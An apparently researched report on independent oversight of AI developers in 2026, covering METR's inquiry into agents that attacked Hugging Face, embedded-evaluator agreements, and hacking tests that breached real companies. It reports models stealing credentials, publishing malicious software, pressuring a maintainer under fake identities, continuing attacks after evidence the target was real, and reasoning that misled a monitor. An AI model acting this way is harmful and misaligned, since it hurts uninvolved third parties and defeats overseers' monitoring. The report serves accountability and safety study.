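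METR disclosed how its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its work. It pushed back on redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason to. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a customer or regulator would want to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

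### Six days at OpenAI

After an incident, investigators have to work out what happened and why. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could do this when AI agents misbehave. The next day, it agreed with OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

According to The Decoder, METR proposed that investigators find out which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents had reasoned, whether they had deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

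OpenAI received the narrower kind of outside review. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still running. Most of the agreed questions came from METR's proposal, and OpenAI added one about whether the hacking benchmark the agents were working on had contributed to their behaviour.

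The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen related behaviour in training since May and the agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The inquiry therefore produced a fairly detailed account of what the agents did, but little about why OpenAI had ended up with agents that would do it.

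The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

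They then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a good check because it tested, without relying on OpenAI's word, whether OpenAI had given them nearly everything. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted.

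Three people couldn't read all of this in six days, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data when it made a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

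Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but couldn't rule out that it had and wasn't confident of being able to notice. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's product read its confidential data.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, called the result "not exactly a complete study", citing the short visits and the reliance on AI. METR itself describes its answers as preliminary, and thinks the same investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

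OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, which would have been useful for working out the cause. METR didn't see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication, so it didn't confirm any of the claims in it.

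### The seven questions

Pay differed little between these exercises, since METR takes no fee for its risk assessments. The answers to the other six questions varied more.

| Question | gpt-oss review | Reviews of Anthropic's reports, to May 2026 | *Frontier Risk Report* | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the criteria? | OpenAI, with unpublished thresholds | Anthropic made the claims, METR graded them | METR | No pass mark, only questions of fact |
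| Who set the scope? | OpenAI | Anthropic wrote the report under review | METR, in a pilot the companies agreed to | Both sides, within dates OpenAI chose |
| What evidence could METR demand? | OpenAI chose the documents and answered questions | METR could ask, with no stated right to an answer | METR could ask, and companies could leave | METR could ask, but not search OpenAI's systems |
| What conclusion did it give? | Recommendations | Its level of agreement with each main claim | Its own view of the risk | Preliminary answers |
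| Who received it? | OpenAI, then the public after approval | Anthropic, then the public after review | Each company privately, then the public without approval | OpenAI, then the public after redactions |
| What followed from a bad finding? | OpenAI explained which advice it rejected | No set consequence | No set consequence | No set consequence |

The reviews of Anthropic's reports are the closest to an audit in form, because each gives a definite opinion on a definite claim. But Anthropic and METR have no shared standard for how much evidence a company needs to call a risk "very low". So in May, METR could find the evidence inadequate and still agree with the conclusion, and nobody could say whether Anthropic had passed.

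The *Frontier Risk Report* gave METR the most freedom to publish, but the companies could leave before METR used that freedom. METR could best check whether it had the full record in the Hugging Face inquiry, though only for the period OpenAI had chosen.

Timing also limits the effect of a negative finding. Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for three months when METR published its view that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic could correct its report, but the finding came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

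## Evaluators working inside the companies

Most of METR's reviews relied on what a developer chose to send, and its investigators at OpenAI left after six days. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised a more lasting arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

### The September pledges

Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the three steps he proposed. Developers would host the evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought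 these steps had become more urgent because models were increasingly able to build their successors and because there had been a series of safety incidents, some at Anthropic. That same week, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

Amodei wanted the evaluators to do much more than test models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that they would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. They could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company does what it claims. Amodei also thought companies would find it easier to set standards together if evaluators could verify what each was doing, presumably because a company can keep a burdensome promise more easily when someone can confirm that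 its competitors are keeping it too.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, regardless of what other companies did. It promised them a permanent place, the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and the right to publish without its editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea and said "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed the idea, but cautioned that a handful of entities shouldn't control the oversight.

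### Accenture and the open letter

Six days later, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty's work will include red teaming, testing safeguards, and assessing whether models behave as Anthropic intends.

Outside testers already do all of these things, but Faculty would do them from inside the company. Anthropic said that embedded evaluators could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak directly to employees. But it also said that there were no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report, and many details were still open.

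Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or 20 times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Accenture's independence is a bigger concern than its resources. Accenture and Anthropic have a joint business group, which came out of a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as a qualification for the job. But Accenture gained that knowledge by helping businesses deploy AI, and a damning report on Anthropic's Claude models could hurt the two companies' joint business.

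Anthropic also pays for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent. The deal isn't exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

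The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on minimum conditions for embedding on the day of the Accenture announcement. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The forum wants every leading developer to embed evaluators and let them examine its models, its training, deployment and oversight practices, and any serious incidents. It says developers shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, who should keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, their access and the wider terms of the work.

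Accenture doesn't appear to meet the letter's rule against other significant business, but the letter's rules allow Anthropic to pay Accenture as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The letter's standard on pay is therefore less strict than what Anthropic considers ideal. The Forum's members also have an interest in these rules, since some of them want the same work as Accenture, but that doesn't make the rule about other business a bad one.

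### METR's agreement with Anthropic

On 15 October, after talks in which both companies had sought more control over publication, Anthropic announced much stronger terms for METR. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

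METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. According to Reuters, METR has promised that its report will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work".

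Accounts of the agreement differ on whether protected information is withheld from METR or can only be redacted from its report. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as grounds for redaction. A later version of the same Reuters story says customer data, privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. The difference matters most for architecture, because a model's design can affect how much reasoning it can do without writing it down. An evaluator who has seen the design can take this into account and leave the details out of the report, but one who hasn't may have to trust Anthropic on that point.

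METR is the only evaluator known to have these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. In October, it described its other partnerships as early, with less access and weaker publication rights.

| Tier | Work and access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information than in tier 1 | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | – |
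| 3 | Access like an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, after a pilot review of the same subject in the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. It was also in talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

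A probation period makes sense for an evaluator that has never handled a developer's secrets. But Anthropic can block a new evaluator's first report, which is the one the evaluator most needs to get right to move up from Tier 1. Tier 1 therefore doesn't meet Amodei's pledge that evaluators could publish without editorial control, although METR's terms largely do.

Even METR's terms allow a lot of redaction. Two weeks after the announcement, METR finished its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. The right to object in public is useful here, but readers still can't see the evidence.

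METR funds the work itself. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties are less direct than Accenture's but may still affect how people who already distrust Anthropic view METR's judgements.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI calls the four groups "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that they can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the responsible researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under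 September's White House accord.

Each evaluator has its own question and terms. The table draws on the passages from the announcements that thezvi quotes.

| Evaluator | Question | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and would OpenAI's safeguards notice? | Four months | For the first stage: selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers | Two reports, with possible redactions |
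| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | A first phase on that run; a further assessment of monitoring depends on agreeing its scope | Samples of the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI promises reports from the programme, without separate terms for METR |
| Transluce | How good and complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | No public results on internal-only models |
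| Goodfire | What do a model's internals show about problems in training? | A continuing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons as the work goes on, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's team of six will assess four claims about OpenAI's models. The first is that training did not give the models an incentive to work covertly against OpenAI. The others are that strong tests and red teaming don't bring out such behaviour, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

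This is more like an audit than most external testing because Apollo has definite claims to check. But while a single example could disprove the claim about internal use, Apollo needs a representative record of what the models did to support it. Behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged won't be enough, because the monitors would have missed anything a model successfully hid. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR used randomly chosen messages to estimate how complete its evidence was. Apollo will need a similar way to check whether the records it sees are representative.

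METR's assessment is better suited to finding what OpenAI's monitors missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. METR can sample those attempts and checkpoints from different stages of the run, and design its own searches and experiments, so it can look for misbehaviour that nobody flagged and perhaps see when it began. METR sets its own priorities, but only within this one run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. METR staff had already tested the monitoring of internal AI agents at both companies.

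Transluce's first assessment covers the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether a model behaves as intended after its later stages of training. If those tests are weak, OpenAI could release a badly behaved model without realizing it. A follow-up planned for 2027 would include information on how test results influence release decisions, which outsiders have rarely been able to examine.

Goodfire's work is the least like an independent evaluation, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve OpenAI's models. Thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. According to a report by The Information that thezvi relays, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, but helping a developer fix its models is different from telling the public how safe they are.

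### What employees tell evaluators

Apollo's most unusual term bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could check the system's records for a gap and, if it found one, publish the finding. Without access to those records, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, readers would learn that Apollo had been unable to confirm something, but not what the engineer had said.

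The rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong or know only part of a story. But it works badly for things that leave no record, such as a manager quietly pressing a team to finish a safety review early. Evaluators most need to talk to people about these things.

OpenAI keeps a list of employees Apollo can talk to. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about management might reasonably decide not to approach Apollo. In October, the day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

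### The two companies side by side

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, the best that company has announced, with those at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people from Apollo |
| Duration | Amodei pledged a permanent presence | Apollo four months, Transluce six weeks at first |
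| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A set question for each evaluator |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Material selected for each evaluation |
| Limits on access | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture | No internal Slack; OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
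| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI pre-approves the staff Apollo can talk to |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings | OpenAI can't have Apollo's findings redacted simply for being unfavourable; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
| Disputed redactions | METR can object publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
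| Compliance with the company's own policies | METR can assess it | None of the four questions covers it |

Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to what both companies promised in September. OpenAI's terms may be more generous in one respect, since the access it may grant includes source code, which could reveal the kind of architectural detail that Anthropic protects. But OpenAI hasn't promised all of this access to every evaluator. Apollo's publication terms at OpenAI also look better than SecureBio's at Anthropic, because SecureBio needs approval to publish at all.

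### The objections to OpenAI's programme

Critics' strongest objection is that OpenAI's evaluators won't check whether the company follows its own safety policies. Thezvi considers checking this the main purpose of embedding evaluators, and it was the first task Amodei gave them. Apollo might come across a broken commitment while studying internal use, and Transluce's follow-up might show whether OpenAI takes its test results seriously. Neither has a general mandate to compare what OpenAI does with what it has promised.

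In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, including an analysis of internal incidents. According to Mother Jones, it wanted outside researchers to have access comparable to an employee's when studying similar questions, including access to training code and simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. A survey of one training run can't show whether the same problems appear in others, although the largest run is a sensible place to start.

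Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to employees helps outsiders find what they have overlooked. Slack messages would have the further advantage of having been written before anyone knew an evaluator would read them.

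Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an evaluator's team. A developer has good reason to vet people who will see its unreleased models. But it could also use this approval to keep out someone it considers too critical, and outsiders would have trouble telling why that person was rejected.

Duration is also a problem. If work started when the agreements were signed, Transluce would finish its first assessment in late December and Apollo would leave in mid-March. Four months is much longer than the three days Apollo spent testing GPT-6 Astra. But an evaluator who leaves in March can't see whether OpenAI changes anything in April, and Amodei's case for embedding depended on the evaluators staying.

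OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who now leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. OpenAI says the evaluators contributed to the protocols, which are meant to balance access with security and confidentiality.

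The lack of standards explains why the details are unsettled, but not really why OpenAI chose short engagements and approved lists a month after Anthropic had announced looser terms. Still, some critics consider the programme worthwhile. Nathan Calvin, who called the scope of METR's assessment extremely narrow, thinks the collaborations are reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step. Thezvi is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners and useful questions, but doesn't think the company has kept Altman's promise, which seems right as far as employee-like access is concerned.

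### The dismissed researchers

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. According to thezvi, they had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, blames his dismissal on his contact with outside safety organisations, while OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information.

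Balesni has also said that in his last week at the company, he saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and "nobody had a good answer". All three researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from that promise, and argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

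The three know OpenAI better than most of its critics do, but they are also in a dispute with it. Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is right without knowing what the three shared and what the rules said. The chilling effect they warned of is plausible on either account, because people who aren't sure what they may share will probably share much less than the rules allow. An approved list may help by giving the people on it clear permission to talk, but it does nothing for a colleague who isn't on it and has something to report.

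### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison fits the basic idea quite well, because an inspector who is there all year can see how a bank makes decisions and whether it fixes its problems, while a visitor mostly sees what the bank has prepared.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He contrasted METR's team at Anthropic with the examiners at large banks, who work on site in teams, rotate staff, and review processes that have been examined for decades. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing its own evaluations. In his experience of security audits, small teams find real problems in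 the areas they reach and leave the rest unexamined. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

Krell's concern is plausible, given that METR and Redwood had to hand most of their Hugging Face analysis to AI agents. But six people can be useful if they choose what to examine and Anthropic can't predict where they will look. They could pick one safety commitment, for example, and trace whether staff kept it through a whole training run. They would learn little about the other commitments, so METR would need to be clear about what it hadn't checked.

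The bigger difference between METR and bank examiners is authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank didn't choose and that can order it to change, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which can't order it to do anything. METR's main power is to publish, which bank examiners in the United States generally can't do because their reports are confidential. Publication can embarrass a company into fixing a problem, but it works poorly when the company has redacted the most important evidence or is willing to accept the criticism.

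Legislation could give embedded evaluators more of an examiner's authority. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes them as one of five principles for a law on the most advanced AI. It lists testing and auditing as a separate principle, so Amodei doesn't seem to think embedded evaluators make an audit unnecessary.

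## When outside tests reached real systems

Outside tests can themselves cause harm. During hacking tests in 2026, models from four developers broke into the systems of real companies or targeted people who had nothing to do with the tests.

In a typical test, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Capability tests usually run with the model's filters off, so little besides the test environment stops the attack from reaching real computers. If an outside firm built that environment, the developer relies on the firm's engineering to contain the attack.

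Test tasks can add to the risk. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, the security company Irregular sometimes gives a model an impossible task and scores the techniques it tries. This may be a good way to measure ability, but it also encourages the model to look for routes nobody planned for.

### The 2026 cases

Irregular supplied the test environment in all but one of the cases below, and UK AISI ran the other test. Irregular is a Tel Aviv startup with about 45 employees, and its customers include most of the leading American developers. The table leaves out the attack on Hugging Face, which arose in OpenAI's own testing.

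| Date of test | Developer and model | Evaluator | What the model reached | Stated cause | Who disclosed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Irregular | Outside organisations' systems | Internet access left open by mistake | Anthropic, September |
| From April | Anthropic, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | Irregular | Systems of three organisations | The same | Anthropic, 30 July |
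| May | Google, Gemini | Irregular | Systems of three companies | The same | The Wall Street Journal, then Google, 18 September |
| Not published | OpenAI, unnamed model | Irregular | A real website and its data | The same | OpenAI, 4 August |
| Not published | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | One company's internal systems | The same | The Information, then Meta, 5 August |
| 25–28 July | Anthropic, Mythos 5; OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | GitHub, an open-source project, its maintainers and other online services | Deliberate internet access without clear limits on its use | UK AISI and OpenAI, 4 August |

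Anthropic found its first three cases by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) rates the Opus 4.7 case as the most serious. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another case, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third case, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

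UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

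UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The open connection also made the test results less reliable. Some agents left accounts and instructions online that agents in later runs found and used, so the runs weren't independent.

### Who was responsible

Irregular's basic failure was leaving an environment connected to the internet when its customers thought it was sealed. The first known case was in January, and nobody noticed the problem until late July. Irregular had also given a fictional company the name of a real website.

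UK AISI made different mistakes. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Some of its prompts misled agents into believing they couldn't solve the task within its limits. It also had no system designed to monitor the tests live. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and a general security alert revealed them on 28 July. Staff then stopped the tests within about an hour.

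Anthropic wrote the prompts for its tests in Irregular's environment. It told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false, and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic didn't check the connection thoroughly or monitor the runs as they happened. It had spent much of the spring strengthening its security, but later wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

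Splitting duties between the two companies made these mistakes harder to catch. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access. Either company could have tested the connection before a run, but each seems to have relied on the other. UK AISI's test had a similar gap. The institute told agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well.

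Contracts for a single test handle this problem poorly, since one fault at Irregular affected four competing developers. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that contracts should also cover the evaluator's infrastructure. If an evaluator discovers a faulty configuration three months later, it should be able to tell each customer whether their runs used it.

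The models' behaviour also mattered more than Anthropic first thought. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude's stated beliefs didn't justify such strong claims. When its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and gave it clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. When they did the same with the research model that had stopped on its own, it continued the attack in most of the repeated runs.

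Google said that Gemini stopped by itself in all three of its cases, and that the company didn't consider the behaviour misaligned. That may be right, but Anthropic had to revise a similar early judgement.

### How long disclosure took

Anthropic had identified its first three cases by 24 July. It told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account three days later. UK AISI published a week after its security alert. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) published six days later.

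Meta and Google publicly confirmed their incidents only after the press had reported them. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems, and Meta then confirmed the incident. Google's cases took much longer to come out. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, but Google confirmed the breaches about seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had no need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google did inform the three companies, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that it also notified authorities.

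Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular in August whether the flaw had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company declined to answer, although it later said it had already told Google by then. Its contracts may have prevented it from answering.

Irregular published a postmortem on 14 August. According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), the postmortem didn't give the total number of incidents, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of making several breaches sound like one. According to SC Media's summary, Irregular's position is that one evaluation scenario led to all its customers' disclosures. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a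 different scenario.

The January case took about eight months to become public. Anthropic's July search missed it, and staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which Anthropic had asked to review the incidents. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. The company signed an agreement giving METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

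### What testers owe to third parties

The organisations that the models attacked had no contract with the testers and hadn't agreed to take any risk. Before its July post, Anthropic made contact with two of the three it had found, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The organisations depended on Anthropic and Irregular to contain the models, notice when containment failed and warn them.

None of the disclosures mentions a required accreditation for the tester, a required containment standard or a legal deadline for reporting. UK AISI had published its own guidelines on isolating test environments, but those are recommendations. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. She asked Meta when it had told the affected organisations and whether it had notified any federal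 agency.

Another American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). That could help stop an attack, but only after someone had noticed it. In each of Anthropic's four cases, its models ran for about 10 to 34 hours.

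General laws on hacking and negligence may still apply, but Martin says the questions about liability are unanswered. In Anthropic's cases, Irregular had left the connection open, Anthropic had supplied the model and the prompt, and no person had chosen the victims. A court could reasonably blame both Irregular and Anthropic, and a victim would struggle to establish who did what without records that only the two companies hold.

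Secrecy terms could also delay a warning. Under OpenAI's published clauses, a tester might need permission to tell a company that an unreleased model had hacked it. There is no sign that the clauses delayed a warning in 2026, but a contract could remove the doubt by letting testers warn victims immediately.

### The new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It resumed internal ones after adding safeguards, and by 31 August it had resumed external evaluations of unreleased models. It first asked every organisation that tests these models with weaker hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it later described as requirements.

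Under these practices, test environments have no internet access by default, and the tester confirms this before every evaluation. The tester also has the model try to escape, offline and under close supervision, and makes sure the real task can be solved. In the prompt, the tester states what the model may attack and phrases the limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still works as a limit if someone has left the connection open, when the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false. During each run, a monitor ends the test if the model goes beyond the agreed scope.

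In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

OpenAI has published less about what it requires of outside testers. On 4 August it promised to review how it agrees on scope and approves internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, when to stop a test and how to report incidents. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the outcome.

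The detailed requirements in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) apply to the company's own research environments. Work that runs model-generated code now needs stronger isolation. If monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

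UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most evaluation work around the beginning of October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests.

### Containment and scrutiny

These measures make outside tests slower and more expensive. Anthropic wants testers to spend a long time probing an environment before they use it, which would be difficult in the few days evaluators often get with a model. A small evaluator might have to drop its most demanding tests or leave them to larger firms. Developers also judge whether an evaluator's security is good enough, so they could use the new rules to exclude a critic.

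A long pause in testing could also leave a dangerous model without some of its most useful outside tests. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without UK AISI's tests while the institute's highest-risk hacking tests were on hold, though the pause may not have been the reason. Sealed environments make results harder to interpret, as UK AISI found in its fully simulated test of Astra.

Outsiders shouldn't have to bear the risk of a test environment that nobody has checked. Simple precautions, such as testing the connection and choosing a name that no real company uses, would probably have prevented most of the Irregular cases. They barely limit what an evaluator can learn. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, told The Indian Express that companies such as Irregular are needed but that testers need better safeguards.

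Evaluators can't rely on newer models to behave safely in a faulty test environment. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time.

The trade-off is harder for tests like UK AISI's, where internet access helps make the result realistic. Developers could give evaluators more time for these tests and help pay for live monitoring. An independent body could then check the containment, so that developers wouldn't decide which of their critics were secure enough to test their models.

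## What a full independent audit would add

An independent check of a test environment would be a small audit. Someone other than the developer would set a standard, inspect the evidence and report whether the tester had met that standard. A full audit of an AI developer would apply the same process to the company's claims about its models and how it operates.

### How an auditor reaches a conclusion

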